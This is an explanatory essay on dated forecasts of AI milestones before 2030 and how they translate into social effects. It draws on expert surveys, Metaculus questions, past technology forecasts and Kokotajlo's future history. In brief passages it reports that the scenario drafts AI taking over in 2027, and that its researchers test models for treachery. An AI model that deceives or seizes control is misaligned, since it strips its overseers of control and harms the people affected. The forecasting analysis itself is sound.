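# Dated forecasts of AI milestones before 2030 and what they can say about the societies that follow

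## What a dated forecast says, and the step from a date to a society

A dated forecast of an AI milestone is a claim that a particular advance in artificial intelligence (AI) will happen by, or around, a stated date. Since 2021, researchers, economists and professional forecasters have published many such claims with dates before 2030. Some come from expert surveys, some from mathematical models of computing power and research effort, and some from long stories about the near future. The people who publish them mostly care about the dates because of what they expect to follow, such as lost jobs, faster growth or a shift of power between states and companies.

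At the end of 2026, forecasters are arguing over a difference of about two years in when AI milestones will arrive. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027. They place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. If the milestone does arrive in 2027, what follows for a society, and how much of the answer changes if it arrives in 2029 instead?

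We can't answer that from either date alone. The answer depends on what exactly has arrived, how sure anyone was of the date, and how long the effects take to reach people outside the company that built it.

### The event and the rules for settling it

A milestone is a technological event defined closely enough that people can later agree whether and when it happened. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the most popular subject of dated forecasts, is a milestone only once someone defines it, and the definitions in use differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, collects several. One defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another requires the mental versatility of a well-educated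 adult, and a third, usually called "transformative AI", requires an economic change as large as the Industrial Revolution. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

Wording can move a forecast date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116. Part of that 69-year gap presumably reflects the time it takes to put capable machines to work. But Sarma and colleagues also list it as a framing effect, meaning that the researchers may have been responding to the question's wording as much as to the milestone it described.

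Forecasting platforms deal with this by writing resolution criteria, rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. The best-known example is Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probability estimates. To meet the criteria, a single unified software system must, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which human judges try to tell the machine from a person. A copy of the question with the same title on Manifold, a rival site, specifies that the two sides may exchange images and audio as well as text, and that the test is "adversarial", meaning that the judges are instructed to probe for weaknesses.

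Rules like these make a forecast checkable, but a system could meet all of them and still be unable to hold down an office job for a month. Sarma and colleagues point out that narrow targets are easier to hit than broad ones, so the dates on such platforms are probably earlier than dates for AGI in the looser sense. Even a small change in the target can change the date. In a 2026 snapshot, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first "general" one in November 2030.

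The superhuman AI researcher is much closer to something that would matter, but its arrival would be harder to verify. Its definition depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose, and no company is likely to test that in public, so people in 2028 could easily still be arguing about whether it arrived in 2027.

### One date or a spread of dates

A forecast that names a single year usually summarizes a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the possible dates of a milestone. The year is commonly either the modal date, which is the most likely one, or the median date, by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. People often confuse the two, and for AI the mistake matters because the distributions are lopsided. A milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today, but it can be late by any amount or never arrive.

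Here is an invented example, from a forecaster writing at the start of 2027:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The modal year is 2027, the single year with the highest probability. The median is late 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still give odds of three to one against it. The distribution is right-skewed, meaning that it has a long tail towards later dates.

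*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most famous dated scenario, describes AI systems taking over AI research in 2027, the year the team considered most likely for AGI. Their median estimates were later, between 2028 and 2035, according to a footnote. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year and because, as they admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, "it would be annoying to change".

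Newspapers later compared the old mode with the AI Futures Project's newer medians and reported that the forecasts had moved much later. The group objected at length in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The forecasts had moved later, but by less than reported. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. A forecaster's mode and median can be far apart. Eli Lifland's median in January 2026 was January 2035, while the AI Futures Project listed 2028 as his most likely year. One reader asked why the group expected AGI before a superhuman programmer, a lesser milestone, because the reader had compared the modes for one with the medians for the other.

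Group forecasts are lopsided in the same way. In the Metaculus snapshot with a median of November 2030, the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036, from under three years before the median to almost six years after it. In an older snapshot of the question, Metaculus users gave a 1.7% chance that the date would fall after 2199.

A forecast also needs the date it was made, because it can go out of date. In 2020, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070, according to Sarma and colleagues. In October 2025 it was October 2033, and some time after the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, Metaculus showed 15 April 2030.

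The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should stop sorting themselves into camps with short and long timelines. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that when experts keep disagreeing, the right response is a broad distribution. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI but would not rule out its arrival within nine months. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists several mistakes, including using the point estimate and ignoring the error bars. That is probably the most damaging one for anyone reasoning about a society, because a plan for 2038 would have little in common with a plan for next summer.

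### Forecasts, scenarios and conditional forecasts

A scenario is a connected account of one possible future. It may or may not carry a probability, and a date in it need not be a prediction. *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy, but the AI Futures Project calls its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation. It shows governments delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. In the story, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without that action. Both dates are part of the scenario. The group's members publish their own forecasts separately, and those forecasts differ.

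Adding detail to a forecast makes it less likely to be entirely right. If a story contains ten developments, and each has an 80% chance given all the earlier ones, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true but that working through specifics is valuable even when the particular version is unlikely. Vividness does not make a scenario more probable, and one wrong detail does not invalidate the rest.

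A conditional forecast predicts one thing on the assumption that another happens. Many forecasts that look unconditional also depend on an assumption. The prediction of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 holds, in the words of Lifland and colleagues, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A reader who expects governments or companies to slow AI development would therefore expect a later date. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that collective action to pace AI would lengthen everyone's timelines. Even without such action, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

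The conditional forecasts that bear most directly on society assume the milestone has been reached and estimate what would follow. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 such questions. For US employment as a share of population five years after AGI, Metaculus users gave a median of 39.7%, with the middle half of the distribution between 17.7% and 55.6%. Only 28 people had answered, and that range includes both a serious contraction of work and its near disappearance. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?*, 181 forecasters put the chance at 25%. None of these forecasts is tied to a calendar year. Dating them requires a separate forecast of when AGI arrives, and they can't be scored if it never does.

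The usual test of how far to trust a forecaster's probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should occur. Calibration does not show whether a forecaster knows much, because someone who gives every question the average rate can be perfectly calibrated but useless. Measuring it also takes many settled questions. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, someone who had put the chance of one by then at 60% had still given that outcome a 40% chance.

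Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus with strong calibration on resolved questions, but they doubt that this carries over to an unprecedented event years away. They also note that few AGI questions have resolved, which leaves little to check AGI forecasts against. Their doubt seems right, because a good record on next month's model releases is some evidence of care and good habits, but much weaker evidence that a forecast of the labour market in 2035 will be accurate.

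### Capability, deployment and society

Much of the confusion about what dated AI forecasts mean for society comes from conflating three stages that Sarma and colleagues separate. The first is capability, when some system can do a task, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when firms and individuals build the capability into products and everyday work. Society measurably changes only in the third stage, in productivity, employment, national security or the balance between states.

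AI researchers usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so two forecasts with very different dates may both be correct. Sarma and colleagues give the example of one person who predicts "AGI by 2030" and another who predicts no major labour impact until 2045. Suppose a company has a system in late 2029 that can do most office work. It may hold the system back for a year or two for legal or security reasons, or sell it at a price few customers will pay. Hospitals, insurers and courts then have to change their procedures, decide who is liable for mistakes, and retrain or dismiss staff. A large effect on national employment figures could easily take until the 2040s to appear.

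However, the two claims are compatible only if the economist's reason is delay. An economist who expects no labour effect before 2045 because AI will not be good enough before then disagrees with the first forecaster. If the disagreement is about delay, the question is how long the stages take, and the evidence on that is mixed. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also speed up its own adoption, as Sarma and colleagues note, and older technologies would then be a poor guide.

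The delay also depends on the effect in question. A system that is very good at breaking into computers can do harm long before most firms have bought it, so security effects may come with little delay. People also use "timelines" to mean different things, which a single date cannot cover. Mowshowitz lists six, including the time until a system with particular capabilities exists, the time until some impact in the physical world, and the time until everyone is dead.

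Some effects come before the milestone, because investors, students and governments act on what they expect. A published forecast can therefore change the thing it is about, which is called reflexivity. Metaculus users list this among the factors bearing on the AGI question. According to one entry, the act of forecasting "changes the forecast itself".

### From an arrival date to a social effect

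The step from a date to a society can be written as a sum. Let M be the milestone, S the social effect, and T the year by which one wants to know whether S has happened. Then:

P(S follows by T) = Σ P(M arrives at t) × P(S follows by T, given that M arrived at t)

Each term in the sum is the chance that the milestone arrives at date t, multiplied by the chance that the effect then follows by T. The sum covers every possible arrival date up to T. The second factor depends on the delay, or lag, between the milestone and the effect.

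All the figures in the next table are invented. The effect could be any large change, such as AI doing half of all office work, and T is the end of 2030.

| Milestone arrives | Chance | Time left | Chance the effect follows in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 20% | 3 years | 70% | 14% |
| End of 2028 | 30% | 2 years | 50% | 15% |
| End of 2029 | 20% | 1 year | 30% | 6% |
| Total | 70% | | | 35% |

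The other 30% covers arrival at the end of 2030 or later, or never, and adds nothing to the chance of the effect because no time is left for it. So a 70% chance of the milestone gives a 35% chance of the effect. A newspaper that reported 70% as the chance of the effect would be off by a factor of two, even if all its facts about the technology were right.

A subtler mistake with the same figures is to add the medians. The median arrival date is the end of 2028, because 20% and 30% make 50%, and the median lag is two years. Adding them makes it seem that the effect has an even chance of happening by the end of 2030, but the real figure is 35%. Medians do not generally add in this way, and with long tails on the late side, the true median tends to fall later than the sum.

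The table also shows how much it matters, for this made-up effect, whether the milestone arrives in 2027 or 2029. If the milestone were certain to arrive at the end of 2027, the chance of the effect by the end of 2030 would be 70%. If it were certain to arrive at the end of 2029, the chance would be 30%. The two years make a large difference because the lag is short. With a long lag, the chance that the effect follows the milestone might be 10% within three years, 5% within two and 2% within one. The chance of the effect by the end of 2030 would then drop to about 4%, even though the arrival chances are unchanged and the milestone is still 70% likely. In that case, knowing the exact arrival date would help very little in predicting the society of 2030.

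Few forecasters publish estimates of both when AGI will arrive and how long it will then take to be widely used. Alexander comes close. He gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In *My AI Opinions* he separately defines a "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years. If the length of the gap does not depend on the arrival date, multiplying the two 25% chances gives a one-in-sixteen chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and AI is doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. Arrivals in 2028 or 2029 with an even shorter gap would add a little. So Alexander's estimates give AGI a substantial chance of arriving by 2027 but make it very unlikely that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030.

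That "if" is a large assumption. Alexander says the gap could close very fast if AI becomes superintelligent at organising its own spread, or very slowly if regulation stands in the way. An early arrival might come with explosive progress and a short gap, or it might catch institutions unprepared and be followed by a long one. The second factor in the formula therefore carries the condition "given that M arrived at t", and using one lag figure for all dates is a simplification. The sum also leaves out effects that don't depend on the milestone. For example, many people could lose their jobs to weaker AI or an ordinary recession, so a forecast of total unemployment would need a further term for those cases.

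The cases below start with technology roadmaps from the 1960s onwards, whose dates have long passed, followed by AI scenarios, expert panels, economists' forecasts and a fictional crisis that moved share prices. Some authors worked mainly on the arrival date, others on the lag, and a few declined to give probabilities. Together the cases cover every part of the sum, and most give dates or effects specific enough to compare with what had happened by December 2026.

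## Earlier technology roadmaps and how they fared: RAND 1964, The Year 2000, Kurzweil and the chip industry

Few forecasts of AGI have resolved, so we have to look at older forecasts to judge how well people predict when large technological changes will happen. In 1964 researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian institute that worked mostly for the US Air Force, asked panels of experts when various inventions would arrive. Three years later Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. The chip industry wrote roadmaps for its own progress and then tried to meet them.

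These forecasters did much better on computers than on most other technology. It is harder to say how well they did on society, because the people who graded their forecasts mostly looked at those about devices.

### The expert panels of 1964

The RAND study made the Delphi method famous. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The aim is to pool their judgement without a meeting, where a good speaker or a senior colleague can sway everyone else. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, describe six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, about half were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel went through four rounds, roughly two months apart.

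In the first round, members of the science panel listed inventions they considered both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, which produced 49 items. In the second, each member spread probabilities over a series of periods for every item. Gordon and Helmer then found the year by which each member gave an item a 50% chance, and took the median of those years. For drugs that change a person's personality, the median was 2050.

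They suspected that people were reading the question differently, so in the third round they reworded it to ask about widespread and socially accepted use. They also asked anyone with an unusually early or late date for a reason. The median fell to 2000. In the fourth round, panel members saw the majority view and the argument of a minority who expected a wait of 50 years or more, because research had barely begun and public hostility would cause delays. The median fell again, to 1983.

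The date had moved 67 years in about four months. Gordon and Helmer thought the clearer wording had probably narrowed the range of answers, but they were less sure why the median had moved, since some panel members had dropped out and others had joined. Across all the questions they repeated, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This growing agreement did not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate, because people can converge after hearing a good argument or after seeing what everyone else thinks. A decade later, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in another RAND report, *Delphi Assessment*. The expert panels that now forecast AI for 2030 still use some of the method.

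Here are some of the panels' final dates, next to what happened:

| Item | Median | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communication | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat's satellites covered the globe in 1969 |
| Cheap, simple birth control, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Millions of women used the pill by 1970 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Forecasts improved gradually, so no single date settles it |
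| Wide, accepted use of personality-changing drugs | 1983 | 1980–2000 | Arguable: Prozac and similar antidepressants became common around 1990 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station by December 2026 |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Did not happen |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Not by 2000; language models began to handle such tests in the 2020s |
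| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Vaccines still target particular diseases |
| Feasible correction of some inherited defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | French doctors reported a first clear success in 2000 |

The gene therapy forecast is impressive. The pill forecast is less so, because American women could already buy the pill in 1960. Every clear miss was a development that came later than forecast or never came, though nine items picked for illustration can't establish a rate. The space forecasts were also too early. Gordon and Helmer used the panels' median dates to describe a 1984 with a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and a 2000 with people landing on Mars. The space panel made its forecasts while the programme's budget was still rising, and the budget then fell.

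The social forecasts are fewer and mostly less accurate. The population panel's medians implied 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. Extending the historical curve would have given higher numbers than the panel's. The automation panel expected machines to displace 25% of the workforce by taking over office work and services, with a median date between 1974 and 1979. Offices did automate, but US employment grew by more than ten million in those five years. The panel also saw a moderate to high probability that governments or employers would shorten the working week by a fifth to reduce unemployment, but the standard American week is still 40 hours.

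A third of the automation panel expected social upheaval, while the majority thought retraining and other measures would prevent serious disruption. Gordon and Helmer themselves imagined a society, which they did not date, in which only the ablest people were needed to run the economy and earning a living had become "a privilege". The passage could appear almost unchanged in an AI scenario from 2026, which is a reason to treat both with some caution.

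The panels were at least candid about their uncertainty. When the median answer put an event x years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two-thirds of x to five-thirds of x. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, that meant 1988 to 2024. The dates by which respondents were 90% confident an event would happen were also about 1.8 times as far away as their 50% dates. Their forecasts had a long tail towards later dates, as AI timelines do today.

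### A hundred innovations by 2000

Kahn and Wiener worked at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn had co-founded. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) drew on five years of the institute's work, and they based its dates on their own judgement, without formal polling. They listed "one hundred technical innovations very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". They wrote that a responsible expert could argue that each was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases.

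Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight technical experts each score every item on the list from 1 to 5. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, explains that 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 4 and 5 predictions that were wrong or absurd. An item counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items met that standard.

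Accuracy differed widely between fields. Albright sorted the hundred items into nine groups, and in computers and communication about 80% were correct. In every other group, including health, defence and transport, about half or fewer were correct. The best-rated items included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst-rated.

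Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing performance was already rising steadily and costs were falling, which let more people experiment and find new uses. A forecaster could extend those trends to estimate what would become affordable, but hibernation had no comparable trends. The economist John Kay argues that anyone who had projected the pace of change in materials, transport and medicine forward from 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Kay also notes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but people did not want them, so a correct forecast of the technology would still have been wrong about how people shopped.

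A 45% hit rate reflects worse on Kahn and Wiener the more confident they were. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities that they rated as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought the first hundred items were all more likely than those, they must have given each a probability above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. That seems right, although the error would be smaller if "great likelihood" meant 65 to 90%.

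Muehlhauser also points out that there is no baseline. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to put probabilities on the same hundred items, so we don't know which of the successes were obvious at the time.

The list and its grading contain little about social consequences. Kahn and Wiener put those mainly into what they called surprise-free projections, broad pictures of the world in which current trends continued without great shocks. They did not present these projections as likely, and wrote that one might be more probable than any of 999 alternatives and still have much less than a 1% chance of coming true. Similarly, the most likely year for AGI can still have a low probability.

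### Kurzweil's dated lists

Kurzweil applied Albright's kind of reasoning to almost everything. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he projected the exponential growth in computing power per dollar and described what people would do with the machines of each date. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he began studying trends because he thought technology businesses fail mostly because of bad timing.

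Kurzweil graded his own predictions more generously than outsiders did. Andy Hines, who runs a foresight programme at the University of Houston, cites Kurzweil's claim that 78% were exactly right and only 3% wrong, with the first figure rising to 86% if those he rated "essentially correct" are included. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), volunteers rated slightly under a third of the statements on the 2009 list true and about a third false, with the rest in between. About half were rated true or weakly true. Dan Luu, a much stricter grader, gave Kurzweil 7%.

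Much of the gap comes from wording. Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. When challenged, he argued that a chip with several processor cores contained several computers, so the total would soon pass a dozen. One volunteer complained about a sentence predicting that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% even though the only interesting claim was wrong.

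A second group of 34 volunteers graded 105 statements from the 2019 list. They rated about 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and about half false. About a quarter of these twenty-year forecasts were rated true or weakly true, compared with about half of the ten-year forecasts. The comparison is unusually clean because the same author made both sets of forecasts in the same book, and volunteers graded both on similar scales.

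The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, all of which they judged false. These concerned virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. The two statements they rated most accurate were social predictions that a human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would remain a major political problem despite strong encryption. Both describe an existing problem continuing, which is usually easier to predict correctly than a change, so they don't show that Kurzweil was better at forecasting society than devices.

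Two other social predictions for 2019 were that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. Neither was true in 2019, but both became true in 2020, at least for a time. The technology had been good enough for years before the pandemic gave people a reason to use it. Even a forecaster who had correctly predicted when video calling would arrive could not have used that date to predict the change in 2020.

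Some of Kurzweil's other missed predictions came true several years late, including live captions, speech transcription and machine translation in ordinary conversation. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* found his software predictions much better than those about hardware and biology. His best-known date is 2029, for a computer that passes the Turing test.

### How far to trust a hit rate

A score like 45% depends a good deal on the grader's choices. Hines independently graded Kahn and Wiener's hundred items and found that 49% had clearly occurred, close to Albright's result. Another 25% had come close, so a lenient grader could have reported 74% from the same facts. Kurzweil's score depends on whether a prediction with three of its four parts right counts as mostly true, as false, or as four separate predictions. One critic who required every part to be basically right put him at 10 to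 20%, but he scored more than 50% on a more forgiving scale.

These forecasts are also famous. People grade Kahn and Kurzweil because their books sold, and a bold, wide-ranging book probably sells better than a careful one. The many forgotten reports could have been better or worse. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found only a few systematic gradings of large collections of forecasts, and judged that they all had serious limitations. A well-designed experiment on long-range forecasting would take at least ten years to give results.

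The broader evidence agrees with the cases on two points. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. The paper also found that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when, and that predicted dates were too late about as often as too early. This last finding counters the impression, which the RAND and Kurzweil lists give, that technology always arrives late.

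The exact year in a forecast may be less informative than it seems, and a forecaster who names 2030 might just as easily have named 2029 or 2032. In *Hindsight to foresight*, Barbosa, Lyra and colleagues (2024) collected 214 dated events from ten years of articles in a futures journal. About three-quarters fell on round years, 51 of them on 2030 alone. The researchers suspect that authors round their dates, sometimes to give them more impact.

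This record is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI technology before 2030. Their horizons are short, and many extend measured trends in computing, where Kahn and Wiener did best. But the most important milestones can't be predicted just by extending a price trend. RAND's panel knew that computers were improving and still expected a machine with a very high IQ decades too soon. There is hardly any record of how forecasts of social consequences fared.

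### Chip roadmaps and reflexivity

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. The pattern became known as Moore's law and roughly held for decades, which makes it one of the most successful long-range technology forecasts. But the chipmakers who read the forecast also determined whether it came true.

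A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals, measuring tools and design software, from different companies, at about the same time. A supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to, and one that is late holds up everyone else. To coordinate this work, American chip makers published a joint roadmap from 1992, which became international at the end of the decade. It set out year by year how small the features on a chip should be and what each kind of equipment would have to do. It also marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, so that researchers knew where to work. Companies planned their spending around the dates, and that spending helped to produce the chips on time.

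This is reflexivity at work. Gordon and Helmer had already worked out its logic in 1964, when one of their panelists objected that some predictions might cause or prevent the events they described. Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability x, and write f(x) for the probability that it then really has. If nobody reacts, f(x) is the same whatever the forecaster says. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, f(x) rises with x, and if it is self-defeating, f(x) falls. The forecast is consistent when

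f(x) = x

so that the announced probability is still correct after everyone has heard it.

If f(x) is the chance of an event after a forecaster announces probability x, an invented self-fulfilling forecast might have f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, and a self-defeating one f(x) = 0.75 − 0.5x. In both cases, 50% is the only announcement that matches the resulting probability. If the forecaster announces 90% instead, the event has a 74% chance in the first case. In the second, people become alarmed and act, and the chance drops to 30%. Because a consistent forecast exists in both cases, they illustrate Gordon and Helmer's point that reflexivity does not make honest forecasting logically impossible.

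They also noted that a self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one consistent answer. In the chip industry, for example, if every supplier expects a new generation in two years, each has a reason to be ready by then, but if they all expect it in three, each has a reason to wait. Either date could be correct once published, so choosing between them is partly a decision about what to build, even if it is published as a forecast.

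The roadmap helped the industry produce new chips, but publishing it also helped make its dates wrong, which its writers had not planned. In the mid-1990s it was based on about three years between chip generations. Each company could see the date its rivals were aiming for and tried to beat it, and the actual interval shortened to about two years. Later editions had to move their dates earlier.

Agreeing on targets did not free the chip industry from physical limits. The 2001 edition of its roadmap projected chips running at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but heat limited clock speeds to roughly a third of that. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine patterns, reached mass production more than a decade after the industry had first planned to use it. Even where the roadmaps were right about chips, they contained almost nothing about how people would use them, and nobody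 could have predicted the social effects of the smartphone from their tables of transistor sizes.

AI forecasts have a similar audience of investors and laboratories, and a forecast of rapid progress can attract the money needed to achieve it. A story about an economic crisis in 2028 moved share prices in 2026. A forecast of harm can also help prevent it. Gordon and Helmer gave the example of an announcement that the United States was about to lose the race to the Moon, which might lead Americans to redouble their efforts and win.

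Forecasts are hard to grade when they prompt people to prevent what they predict. RAND's war panel put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10%, and thought that vigorous use of the measures its members favoured would cut this by about three-quarters. No such war came, but a single decade can't show whether the panel was right about the risk and the remedies or had overestimated the risk from the start. Warnings of mass unemployment from AI by 2030 will be hard to grade for the same reason if governments act on them.

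## What 2026 Looks Like: a future history written one year at a time in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is a history of the years 2022 to 2026 in which each year's events follow from those of the year before. Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published it in August 2021, fifteen months before the release of ChatGPT. This format is riskier than the lists that Kahn, Wiener and Kurzweil mostly published, because in a list one bad prediction does not undermine the next. *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date at the top could take Kokotajlo's history for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since.

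The story was much better on AI products than on what AI would do to politics.

### One year at a time

The essay began at an online workshop where people wrote short stories about the future of AI. Some invented a character and described a day in 2035. Kokotajlo instead wrote a timeline with dates, then expanded it. In an interview with Sun (2025), *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he guessed that the work had taken roughly two months at half time.

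He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, treated it as having happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on. Most authors know their ending and arrange the plot to reach it, he argued, whereas real events only run forwards. The chance that the whole story comes true is then

P(story) = P(2022) × P(2023 given 2022) × … × P(2026 given 2022 to 2025)

Every factor is below one, so the product shrinks with each year added. Kokotajlo knew this and wrote that he fully expected the world to diverge quickly from his story.

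A less obvious weakness of the method is that choosing the most likely next year at each step can miss the most likely path overall. Suppose next year has a 60% chance of being good for chipmakers and a 40% chance of being bad. A good year could lead to any of six equally likely outcomes, so each of those paths has a 10% chance. A bad year has a 90% chance of leading to one particular outcome, so that path has a 36% chance. A writer who always picks the most likely next year will start with the good one and miss the 36% path.

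Each later year is also a conditional forecast. The 2025 chapter describes what would follow from the 2024 that Kokotajlo imagined, and no one can check that if the real 2024 went differently. Graders compare each chapter with real events anyway, which is harder on the author but closer to how people read such stories.

### The story

In Kokotajlo's forecast for 2022, the big technology companies replace GPT-3, OpenAI's text model of 2020, with models that also learn from images and video. People pay for chatbots that are fun to talk to, though intellectuals consider them shallow. Programmers start combining many calls to a model into "bureaucracies" that can search for a USB stick, compare prices and order one when a user asks, though these don't work very well yet.

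By 2023 the largest models have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training one takes a year and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the model earns that back within another year or so. Investors put a lot of money into start-ups whose products mostly fail. Self-driving cars still seem a long way off.

Models stop growing in 2024. Companies refine the ones they have, and the largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Excitement about chatbots fades. New factories begin to relieve the chip shortage, while the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Any effect of AI on GDP is too small to detect.

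The forecast for politics in 2024 is much darker. Russia and others fill American social media with machine-written posts. In the months before Kamala Harris wins an election, political campaigns use polls to find out which content shifts opinion, then train models to produce more of it. Companies adjust their news feeds so that users become less likely to write anything a censor would remove.

In 2025 an AI system learns to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Companies compete by making models run for longer before they answer. Safety researchers set traps in which a model could gain by treachery, and the results are mixed enough to support almost any view.

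In the story's 2026, the Diplomacy technology leads to useful AI assistants. The stock market goes wild, chips run short again and some workers lose their jobs, but world economic growth does not speed up. The internet has split into four territories, dominated by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" set of services with its own email, social network and payment system.

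Kokotajlo's published story ends in 2026. After ChatGPT came out, he revealed that he had also drafted part of 2027, in which AI takes over. He suspected that many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had found the story about right without noticing where it was heading. His own median date for AGI had been around 2029. People have therefore graded the least extreme part of what he had in mind, and a good score on that part is only indirect evidence about the rest.

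### The 2025 grading

In February 2025, a reader turned every meaningful statement in the chapters for 2022 to 2024 into a prediction, even "The hype is building". *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scores each prediction 0 if it was unambiguously wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was right. It also rates difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it.

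| Year | Claims graded | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the rows | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The post's total row mistakenly gives 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, when the yearly rows add up to 9 and 7. It also gives an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, but the yearly rows work out to 1.34.

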